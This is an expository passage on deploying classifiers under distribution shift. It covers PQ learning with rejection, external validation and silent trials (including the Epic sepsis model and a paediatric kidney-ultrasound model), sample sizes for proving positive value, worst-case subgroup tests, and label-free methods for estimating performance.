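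The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with the first on the source cases but disagrees with it on many target cases. The source labels can't show which is right, so the algorithm rejects every input on which they disagree. It repeats the search until no remaining alternative disagrees with the first classifier on more than a small share of the target cases.

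Suppose a bank knows that applicants default if their debt is above some fixed share of their income, but doesn't know the cutoff. In the source data, applicants with debts below 30% of income all repaid, those with debts above 60% all defaulted, and no one fell in between. The trained classifier puts the cutoff at 45%, but any cutoff between 30% and 60% fits the source data equally well. If many target applicants have debts in that gap, Rejectron finds the alternative cutoffs and rejects these applicants. An ordinary classifier might have given some of them high confidence.

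With n source cases and n target cases, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee with probability 1 − δ that Rejectron makes errors on at most 2ε* of target cases and rejects at most ε* of source cases, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures the family's flexibility as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. The family of single cutoffs in the bank example has d = 1, while large neural networks have very high values.

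The guarantee requires a lot of data. With d = 10 and δ = 5%, it allows errors on 19.9% of target cases when there are 100,000 cases of each kind, and on 2.3% when there are 10 million of each. Rejectron may do much better than these worst-case figures, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where ε is the permitted total of errors and rejections.

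Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, explain that a learner needs both the option to reject inputs and access to unlabelled target inputs. If it couldn't reject, it would have to guess about inputs that the source data don't cover. It needs the target inputs to know where its errors would matter, because even a classifier that is wrong about only one rare input would fail if nearly all the target inputs were copies of it.

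### Why coverage can collapse

Goldwasser and colleagues limit rejections on the source data because no method can guarantee few rejections on arbitrary target data. Their limit for target data is

target rejection rate ≤ source rejection rate + total variation distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the bank example, if 70% of target applicants have debts in the gap, the distance is at least 0.7 and coverage can fall to 30%. If all of them do, the algorithm may reject everyone.

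Coverage falls less where the distributions overlap. If some inputs are at most twice as common in the target data as in the source data, and the algorithm rejects 1% of source cases, its rejections of those inputs can't exceed 2% of all target cases. The lost coverage comes mainly from inputs that were very rare or absent in the source data.

Low coverage also weakens the guarantee against harm, because PQ learning counts errors as a share of all target cases, including rejected ones. If this share is q, the classifier's value is

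V = coverage − (1 + k)q

With 10 million cases of each kind in the earlier calculation, q can be up to 2.3%. At k = 10, this limit guarantees a positive value only if coverage is above about 26%. If coverage fell to 4%, more than half of the accepted predictions could be wrong without exceeding the limit, and the value could be as low as about −0.21.

PQ learning doesn't cover concept shift, since it assumes that each input keeps its class. Mislabelled or ambiguous cases weaken its guarantees. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share η of the source and target cases, no method can in general guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below √η. With η = 1%, that is on the order of 10%. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) studies this more realistic setting, with separate limits on target errors and source rejections.

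In small experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues also trained a simple version of their method on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capitals. It was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. For example, a self-driving car trained on dry roads should pull over in a blizzard before it makes a dangerous turn.

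A team can use the main idea without the guarantee by training several models that fit the source data and rejecting target cases on which they disagree. However, the rejected cases may come mostly from one group of people. A skin-cancer classifier that rejected nearly every image of dark skin would make few errors on patients with dark skin, but it would give them almost no benefit. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning when the training data under-represent a group, as with face classifiers trained mainly on light-skinned people. They recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

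## Testing value on labelled data from new conditions

To find out how often accepted predictions will be wrong after a shift, a team needs labelled cases from the new conditions, or from the closest substitute it can get before deployment, because source data can't show this. The table lists the usual tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
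| Later period: train on older cases, test on newer ones | Changes over time at the same site | Differences at other sites, and anything after the last labelled case |
| Held-out site: train on some sites, test on another | Differences in equipment, people and working practices | Conditions that none of the sites has |
| External validation: test the finished model on data from outside the project | The same differences, plus reliance on the developers' own labels and data preparation | Faults in the live data feed, if the test uses stored records |
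| Silent trial: run the model on live cases without acting on its output | Faults in the live feed, and the current mix of cases at that site | How people respond to the output |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends much the same order for models that help doctors choose heart drugs. Small studies with clinicians follow the silent trial, and then a randomised trial compares patients treated with and without the model's help.

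### Later periods and held-out sites

A test on later data should leave the same gap between training and test data as there would be in real use. Hand's bank had to wait two years to learn which loans were good, so a test that began the day after the last training loan would have been too easy. Even a well-designed test covers only changes that have already happened.

In a held-out-site test, a team trains a model on data from all but one hospital, tests it on the remaining hospital, and repeats this for each hospital in turn. This keeps the model from scoring well by learning quirks of the test hospital's cameras or record system. Even a hospital with 50,000 patients is only one observation of how hospitals differ. If a classifier has positive value at all five held-out hospitals, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar hospitals where it would be harmful is 45%. With ten hospitals,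 the bound is 26%. Both figures assume that the tested hospitals are a random sample of those that might use the classifier, which may not be true of hospitals that volunteer for research.

### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

An "external" validation doesn't always test new conditions. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* describes a model trained on the MIMIC-III database and externally validated on 650 patients from MIMIC-IV. Both databases come from the same Boston hospital, so this was closer to a test on a later period. The paper's "internal" validation did use a new site, the researchers' own hospital, but included only 73 patients. Even if the model had predicted all 73 correctly, that would establish positive value only up to a cost ratio of about 24.

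The Epic Sepsis Model performed much worse when outside researchers tested it at a new site. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-record software, released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the AUROC was 0.63.

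At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis and 6,128 didn't. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. If a hospital would accept nine false alerts to catch one case, then k = 1/9. Counting all 843 true alerts as gains gives a value of (843 − 6,128/9)/38,455 = 0.004 per stay. But doctors gave timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients anyway. If only those 183 alerts count, the value is −0.013, and the hospital would have to accept 33 false alerts per useful one for the value to reach zero. Whether the model looks useful or harmful therefore depends on whether the calculation includes what doctors already do.

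Epic and the Michigan researchers also used different labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers considered Epic's definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to doctors, though they didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

The model's measured performance also depended on when it made its predictions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients. When the test included predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers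 suspect that the model was relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as tests and antibiotics. A test of any early-warning classifier should therefore leave out predictions that come too late to change a decision.

Results also varied greatly between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, meaning that almost none of the variation in results was due to chance. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, so an average across hospitals is a poor guide to how the model performs at any one of them.

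### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and each hospital can fine-tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

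For each health system, the researchers chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows the approximate net benefit per 1,000 encounters, calculated from their results, first for a hospital that would accept nine false alerts to catch one case, then for one that would accept four.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold | True alerts | Net benefit, k = 1/9 | Net benefit, k = 1/4 |
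|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 6 | −17 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 11 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 14 | 5 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 6 | 0 |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its net benefit was among the lowest because only 1.8% of its encounters involved sepsis. Michigan's alerts would do more harm than good if a caught case were worth only four false alerts. The thresholds also differ so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's.

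These figures count each patient once, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues also counted individual scores above the threshold, and found that staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 of them to find one case of sepsis beginning within 12 hours. If each evaluation took as much time as a separate false alert, the net benefit at k = 1/9 would be negative at all four systems. A team has to decide whether a "case" is a patient or an alert before it sets k.

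The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the threshold caught about 42% of all cases rather than 60%.

The hospitals were acting on the alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and these orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

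### Silent trials

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model prospectively in its intended setting without affecting patient care. Staff handle every case as usual, so their work provides many of the labels, and the classifier can't influence those labels.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads kidney ultrasounds of children with hydronephrosis, a swelling caused by poor drainage. The model predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. If it could reliably identify kidneys without such an obstruction, more children could avoid painful tests.

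On a random test split, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, identified 92% of obstructed kidneys and correctly classified 69% of the rest as not obstructed. In a silent trial on 523 new kidney examinations, its AUROC was 0.50 and it classified every kidney as obstructed. A clinic that used only the "not obstructed" predictions, to spare children tests, would have had none to act on, so the model's value would have been zero. If the clinic had acted on the "obstructed" predictions instead, 136 would have been right and 387 wrong, for a value of −0.48 even at k = 1.

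The model performed poorly in the silent trial mainly because of the image file format. The training images were JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, AUROC rose to 0.85. They had first suspected differences between the patients, because children in the silent trial were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised AUROC only to 0.51. A test on stored JPEGs from a later period or a held-out site would have missed the format problem.

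Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 examinations. The second trial was necessary because they had used the first trial's results to find the fix. The model cleared about 343 of the 636 unobstructed kidneys and wrongly cleared about 2 of the 75 obstructed ones. If clinicians act only when the model clears a kidney, the model's value is about 0.45 at k = 10 and 0.20 at k = 100. If the examinations are independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among cleared kidneys is about 1.8%, which establishes positive value up to k = 54. But the 711 examinations came from only 202 patients, and errors on the same child are probably correlated, so the real limit is lower.

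A silent trial can also show whether results change over time. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers ran a model silently for six months on 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital and scored it month by month.

Hospitals may find a silent trial easier to approve than live use. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that local managers could approve the test as a service evaluation because the classifier's output was hidden from radiologists. But *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can't directly show that a classifier reduces workload or reporting time. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that healthcare has no formal guidance for these trials, so a team has to write its own rules for how long the trial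 lasts and what counts as success.

### How many labels a test needs

A rejected case adds nothing to value, so the team needs labels only for accepted predictions. To show that a classifier is worth using, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its error rate must be no higher than the break-even error rate, 1/(k + 1). With no errors in m accepted cases, this requires

(k/(k + 1))^m ≤ 0.05

The table gives the smallest number of accepted cases that meets the requirement, including results with one or two errors.

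| Cost ratio k | Break-even error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 32 | 51 | 68 |
| 19 | 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99 | 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to k. One error raises it by more than half, and two roughly double it. Low coverage increases the number of cases the team must run, but not the number it must label. To get 32 accepted predictions, the team needs about 54 cases at 60% coverage and 640 at 5%.

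The smallest possible test, which requires 32 correct requests in a row, often rejects a good classifier. Model A is well worth using at k = 10, but with its 3% error rate it would pass this test only 38% of the time. With 99 accepted requests, the company could allow up to four errors, and Model A would pass 82% of the time.

The team has to fix the size of the test in advance. If it starts with 32 cases, extends the test to 51 after an error and then to 68 after another, it gives a bad classifier three chances to pass. A classifier exactly at break-even would pass 8.9% of the time instead of at most 5%. A team that wants the option of a second round should divide the 5% between the rounds beforehand.

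Labels also have to be accurate. At k = 99, the break-even error rate is 1%, so if 1% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will appear only to break even. A second person should check each apparent error and a sample of the apparent successes, since a wrong label can hide a real mistake.

When labels are expensive, labelling only the most informative cases can improve an estimate of the model's performance. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) label the cases that add the most uncertainty to that estimate. These cases aren't a random sample, so the Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply directly to their error rate. For a decision about deployment, a random sample of accepted cases is simpler and safer.

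### A worked deployment decision

The routing company has bought another business and wants to use Model A for that business's customers. The cost ratio is still 10. The new customers send requests through a web form or leave voicemails, which software transcribes. Model A was built on written requests, so the company decides before the test to evaluate the model separately on each channel.

Model A runs silently on a random sample of 400 requests, with the old confidence threshold. Staff route every request, and a second person checks the ones that Model A accepted.

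| | Web forms | Voicemails | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Accepted | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Wrong | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Error rate among accepted | 2.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Value per request | 0.446 | −0.508 | 0.160 |

Taken together, the results look good, because coverage is the usual 60% and value is positive. But the 95% upper bound on the overall error rate is about 10%. The formula

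lower bound on value = coverage × (1 − (k + 1) × upper bound on error rate)

gives about −0.06. If the company had planned only this overall test, it couldn't rule out harm.

Because it planned two tests, it allows each a 2.5% chance of a bound that is too low. For web forms, the upper bound on the error rate is 6.4%, well below the break-even rate of 9.1%. For voicemails, the measured value is negative, and chance is an unlikely explanation, because 11 or more errors in 60 would occur only 1.8% of the time if the true error rate were at break-even.

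The company therefore limits Model A to web forms and sends every voicemail to staff. Over all 400 requests, this raises the value from 0.160 to 0.313, a saving of about $1.56 per request. The lower bound is 0.13, or about $0.67 per request, assuming the same coverage as in the pilot. The company can check coverage on many more requests without labelling them.

Different results for voicemails would have led to different decisions:

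| Errors in 60 accepted voicemails | What the result shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Value is positive, with the required confidence | Deploy on voicemails too |
| 2 to 5 | Value looks positive, but harm is still possible | Collect more labels |
| 6 to 10 | Value looks negative, but the evidence is weak | Keep voicemails with staff and look for a cause |
| 11 or more | Value is negative, with the required confidence | Stop using this version on voicemails |

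The company can decide against using the classifier without proving that it is harmful, since staff can continue to handle the requests. If the company uses these 60 voicemails to change the threshold or retrain the model, it will need new ones for the next test. As with trying many thresholds, it also can't search the results for a group on which the classifier did well and then use the same voicemails to justify deploying it for that group.

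### Stress tests on the worst-served cases

A pilot measures value for one mix of cases, but that mix may change. If the team knows what the new mix will be, it can reweight the cases it already has, multiplying each by its group's share of the new population divided by that group's share of the test data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) sets out two conditions for this to work. The test data must include every group in the new population, and within each group, both the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and classes must stay the same.

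Reweighting can't make up for a lack of cases. In the earlier example, a test split of 1,000 skin images contained only about 20 from a new lens. To imitate clinics that use the new lens for half their patients, each of those 20 images needs a weight of 25. The estimated accuracy then has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.49 units of value at k = 10 for a classifier that accepts every case.

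If the team doesn't know how the mix will change, it can look for the mix on which the model does worst. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) is about how badly a model could do on any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the data. The team chooses the attributes that may define a subgroup, such as age, income or the length of a text. The table applies the idea to an invented skin classifier at k = 10.

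| Group | Share of cases | Value per case |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients, old lens | 40% | 0.60 |
| Younger patients, new lens | 20% | 0.45 |
| Older patients, old lens | 30% | 0.40 |
| Older patients, new lens | 10% | −0.50 |

The average value is 0.40, but the worst 10% of cases have a value of −0.50. Checking one attribute at a time wouldn't reveal this, because the value is positive for both older patients (0.175) and the new lens (0.133). The worst 20% also include an equal number of older patients with the old lens, which raises the value to −0.05. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one separately.

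They calculate the worst case with the formula

W_α = min over η of { E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α + η }

where Z stands for the chosen attributes, μ(Z) is the expected loss for cases with those attributes, and η is a cutoff. At the minimum, η separates the worst α of cases from the rest. To use the formula here, let the loss be the negative of value. For α = 20%, the best η is −0.40, so W = 0.1 × 0.90/0.2 − 0.40 = 0.05, which again gives a value of −0.05.

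Teams can also ask how small a subgroup must be before the classifier could harm it. In this example, the threshold is 22.5%, and the classifier has positive value for any larger mixture of these groups. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness, and a lower one is better.

The team doesn't know μ(Z) for real data, so Li and colleagues estimate it by training a second model to predict the loss from the attributes. They then use separate cases to find the worst subgroup. They don't just pick the cases with the highest actual losses, because that would only collect the classifier's errors. The second model also makes mistakes, so they add a correction based on the difference between actual and predicted losses in the chosen subgroup.

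Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, look for a model's worst case while keeping part of the population fixed. For example, a diagnostic model may depend on a blood test that some hospitals rarely order. To study that change alone, they vary the rate of testing but keep the distribution of patients' ages and histories the same. When they searched for the worst 60% of cases without this restriction, the subgroup they found had a very different age distribution, so the result would have mixed a change in age with a change in testing.

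Li and colleagues say that the correction used by Subbaswamy and colleagues doesn't remove the bias as intended and that the proof contains important errors. A team can avoid relying on either correction by using half its labelled cases to choose a subgroup where the classifier performs poorly and the other half to measure the classifier's value there. The result is an ordinary average for a real subgroup, although a worse subgroup may exist.

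Subbaswamy and colleagues also warn that these tests can't cover situations that aren't in the data. Reweighting emergency-department patients won't show how a model works in intensive care, where there are events that never happen in an emergency department. It also can't create a new class or camera fault. Poor results on these tests are a good reason to restrict deployment, but a model that does well still has to be tested in the new setting.

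Retraining may not help a group that the classifier serves badly. *Change is Hard* (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare methods for improving accuracy in the worst group. The methods helped with some kinds of shift but not others. Rebalancing the training data did not improve accuracy for groups that were absent from it. The team may have to collect new data or keep those cases on the default path.

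### Testing across prevalence and cost

Class proportions are easier to vary than most other conditions. Under label shift, the classifier accepts the same share of each class as before, so one labelled test set is enough to calculate its value at many prevalences. Take the earlier classifier that accepts positive predictions for 80% of true positives and 0.44% of true negatives. If π is the prevalence of positives, the value of these predictions per case is

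V = 0.8π − k × 0.0044 × (1 − π)

| Prevalence | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.006 | −0.028 | −0.071 |
| 5% | 0.019 | −0.002 | −0.044 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.000 |

At k = 10, the positive predictions are worth accepting only if prevalence is above 5.3%. A team that expects a prevalence between 2% and 10% needs to find out more about its new population or set a stricter threshold for positive predictions.

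Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, combine such results into one score. The user sets the relative cost of the errors and the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. For each prevalence in that range, the method adjusts the classifier's probabilities with Bayes' rule and calculates a form of net benefit. It then averages the results, giving equal weight to equal intervals of the log odds of prevalence, log(π/(1 − π)), because the prevalence of a disease can differ tenfold or more between populations. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000.

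The way a team weights the prevalences in a range can decide whether the average value is positive or negative. At k = 10, with the thresholds fixed, the positive predictions in the table have an average value of 0.006 if every prevalence between 2% and 10% is equally likely, but about −0.002 if every log odds in that range is equally likely. As with a range of cost ratios, the team should also report the values at both ends, −0.028 at 2% and 0.040 at 10%, and the break-even prevalence.

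To detect harm with Flores and colleagues' score, a team also has to subtract the score that the default path would get over the same range. Their version of net benefit adds credit for true negatives and subtracts nothing for false positives, so it can never be negative by itself. The score also assumes that users know the current prevalence and adjust the probabilities to match. A team that will leave its thresholds unchanged should test them unchanged, as in the table.

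The method can help explain differences between groups of patients. Flores and colleagues applied it to predictions of death in intensive care from APACHE IV, a widely used risk score. AUROC was noticeably better for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but their predictions were badly miscalibrated, while those for Caucasian patients were almost perfectly calibrated. At equal prevalence, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. They made up only about 10% of the dataset, and about 10% of patients died, so Flores and colleagues present the result as an illustration and don't generalise from it.

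## Estimating value when the new data has no labels

Labels for new data can take months to arrive. A lender has to wait for loans to fall due, and a bank can't confirm a suspected fraud until someone has investigated it. Unlabelled cases are available at once, and researchers have developed many ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy from them. All these methods need an assumption about how the data changed, because the inputs alone don't determine the accuracy.

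Suppose 100 customers of a newly acquired business ask for their money back, and Model A sends all 100 requests to billing with a confidence of 0.97. The company doesn't yet know how the business handles refunds.

| Requests that belong in billing | Share correct | Value per request at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 0.67 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | −1.20 |

The requests, predictions and confidence are identical in both rows, so no calculation from these alone can show which row is true. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) make the same general point in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, a method that uses only the inputs has to estimate that performance hasn't changed. But the classes of the target inputs could be anything, so the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.

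### Reweighting source cases

Under covariate shift, the relation between inputs and classes stays the same, so labelled source cases can stand in for similar target cases. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) describes three estimators that use this. They work for any measure that averages a loss over cases, so a team can use the cost of each outcome as the loss. The simplest option here is to average value directly, with 1 for a correct accepted prediction, −k for a wrong one and 0 for a rejection.

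The table splits Model A's 1,000 test requests by length. It also shows 1,000 unlabelled requests from a business whose customers write more.

| | Source requests | Accepted | Wrong | Value per request at k = 10 | Target requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 520 | 10 | 0.5125 | 300 |
| Long | 200 | 80 | 8 | −0.04 | 700 |

To use importance weighting, the company pools the source and target requests and trains a model to estimate p(x), the probability that a request with features x comes from the source data. Each source request gets a weight of (1 − p(x))/p(x). The company then adds up the weighted values of the source requests and divides by the number of target requests. Of the 1,100 short requests, 800 come from the source data, so p(x) is 0.727 and the weight is 0.375. Long requests get a weight of 3.5. The short source requests have a total value of 410 and the long ones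 −8, so the estimate is (0.375 × 410 − 3.5 × 8)/1,000 = 0.126, less than a third of the original 0.402.

As with the new-lens images earlier, large weights make the estimate sensitive to individual errors. One more error among the long source requests would lower the weighted estimate by 0.0385 but the unweighted value by only 0.011.

The conditional-loss estimator does not use weights. The company trains a model h(x) on source requests to predict value from the features, then averages its predictions over the target requests. If h gives 0.5125 for short requests and −0.04 for long ones, the estimate is again 0.126.

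The doubly robust estimator combines both approaches. With w(x) for the weight, v for the actual value of a source request and n_t for the number of target requests, it is

V = (1/n_t) × [ Σ_target h(x) + Σ_source w(x)(v − h(x)) ]

Suppose h ignores length and predicts 0.402 for every request. The first sum gives 0.402 per request. But h's predictions are too low for short source requests and too high for long ones, and the weighted correction of −0.276 brings the estimate back to 0.126. Now suppose h is right but the company has the wrong weight for each length. The differences v − h(x) add up to zero within each length, so the correction is zero whatever the weights, and the estimate is still 0.126. In large samples, the estimator needs only h or the weights to be right. It also allows valid confidence intervals when the team fits both with flexible machine-learning methods, which the simpler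 estimators generally don't.

Double robustness doesn't protect against a wrong assumption about the shift. All three estimators need the same conditions as the reweighting described earlier, so a change in who handles refunds would invalidate the estimators. The arrival of voicemails would too, because Model A's source data contained none.

### Data faults that look like a change in customers

Reweighting can also fail when the cases stay the same but the way a system records them changes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers won't renew. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers are losing interest, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because the database join that matches subscribers to their listening records has failed and the system has filled the gaps with zeros. The recorded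 data can look the same in both cases, even though the failed join doesn't cause any cancellations.

The researchers simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of departing subscribers that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. They compared importance weighting, which treats the shift as a change in the subscribers, with optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. Here optimal transport matches each new case to a labelled source case and gives it the same label, so it treats the shift as a recording fault that leaves the true classes unchanged. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

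| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, or when both changes happened together, it was worse than assuming that performance hadn't changed.

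The paper's own method uses records from the data system, such as whether each join succeeded, to identify the fault. It copies the fault onto labelled source cases, reweights them using only features that the fault didn't affect, and runs the model on them. In tests on 12 TableShift datasets with simulated missing values, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.70 percentage points, compared with 2.55 for importance weighting and 3.38 for assuming no change. For the music service, the corresponding errors were 2.95, 4.87 and 13.45 points.

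These tests favoured the method because its inputs included which faults the researchers had introduced. In a separate 12-week simulation of the music service, it missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled. The deterioration was in the data before the researchers added any faults, and they didn't establish its cause. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so a team that trusted the estimate would have found out more than a month late.

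### Estimating new class proportions

If label shift is a better assumption, the team can estimate the new class proportions and use them to calculate the classifier's value. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes the two standard methods for estimating these proportions.

The older one uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for cases of each true class. Take the earlier classifier whose accepted positive predictions cover 80% of true positives and 0.44% of true negatives. If π′ is the new share of positives, the share of all cases that it accepts as positive should be

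0.8π′ + 0.0044(1 − π′)

When 10% of cases are positive, the classifier predicts positive for 8.4% of all cases. Suppose it does so for only 2% of the unlabelled target data. Solving for π′ then gives a prevalence of about 2%. At that prevalence and k = 10, the earlier table gives the positive predictions a value of −0.028 per case, so they have become harmful.

This calculation assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed. Suppose prevalence has fallen to 2%, but a new camera also makes the classifier flag 5% of negative cases as positive. It will then flag 6.5% of all cases. Because the formula counts the extra false positives as disease, it will give a prevalence of 7.6% and a value of 0.020, when the true value is −0.474.

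The other standard method, expectation maximisation, uses the classifier's probabilities. It starts with the source proportions, adjusts every target probability with Bayes' rule, and takes the average adjusted probability of each class as the new proportion. It repeats both steps with the new proportions until they stop changing. Suppose half the source cases were positive and four target cases have positive probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.35. Adjusting the original probabilities for a prevalence of 35% lowers the average to 0.28, the next round lowers it to 0.25, and so on.

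Expectation maximisation has usually been more accurate than the confusion-matrix method, but it needs calibrated probabilities for every class. Zhang and colleagues propose a method with a weaker requirement. It counts the most confident predictions first, then adds the others one by one, adjusting each with the proportions found so far. It consistently beat expectation maximisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it still assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class hasn't changed.

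Label shift also limits how far a classifier's performance can fall. Zhang and colleagues point out that overall accuracy can't fall below the classifier's accuracy on its worst class. The same reasoning applies to value. At k = 10, the classifier in the earlier table of 10,000 cases has an average value of 0.30 on cases that are actually positive and 0.86 on cases that are actually negative. Its average value over all cases must lie between these figures, whatever the new proportions of positives and negatives.

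Inputs and class proportions may also change together, as when a company's cancellation rate rises in some states and falls in others. Chen and colleagues assume a sparse joint shift, in which the class proportions and a few features change. The other features must keep the same distribution among cases that match on the class and the changed features. Their method searches for weights that depend only on the class and the changed features and make the source inputs resemble the target inputs. The answer is unique only if the remaining features differ enough between classes, and their theorem can't guarantee uniqueness if more than half of the features may have changed. On real datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced errors in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

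### Estimates from confidence

The quickest estimate takes the classifier's confidence at face value. If c is the confidence of an accepted prediction, its expected value is c − k(1 − c). Averaging over n cases, with rejected ones counting as zero, gives

V = (1/n) × Σ_accepted (c − k(1 − c))

If Model A accepts 600 of 1,000 requests with an average confidence of 0.97, its estimated value at k = 10 is 0.402. If the real accuracy of those 600 predictions is 95%, the true value is 0.27. Overestimating their accuracy by 2 points therefore raises the estimate by 0.6 × 11 × 0.02 = 0.132.

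If a team accepts only predictions with confidence above k/(k + 1), every term in the sum is positive, so the team can't use this formula to detect harm. The estimated value would be above zero even if every accepted prediction were wrong.

Average thresholded confidence is meant to correct for overconfidence by counting the predictions whose confidence falls below a cutoff. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. To estimate value, a team can apply it to accepted predictions only. Model A got 18 of its 600 accepted test requests wrong, so the company sets the cutoff at the confidence level that exactly 18 of those 600 fall below, say 0.92. It then runs A on 1,000 unlabelled requests. If A accepts 580 and 41 of them have a confidence below 0.92, the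 company estimates 41 errors and a value of (539 − 410)/1,000 = 0.129.

The 41 requests needn't be the ones A gets wrong, as long as the number of requests below the cutoff matches the number of errors. The two numbers will stop matching if the shift changes how confidence relates to errors. For example, if A makes 60 errors on requests for a new department, each with a confidence of 0.99, none of them will fall below the cutoff.

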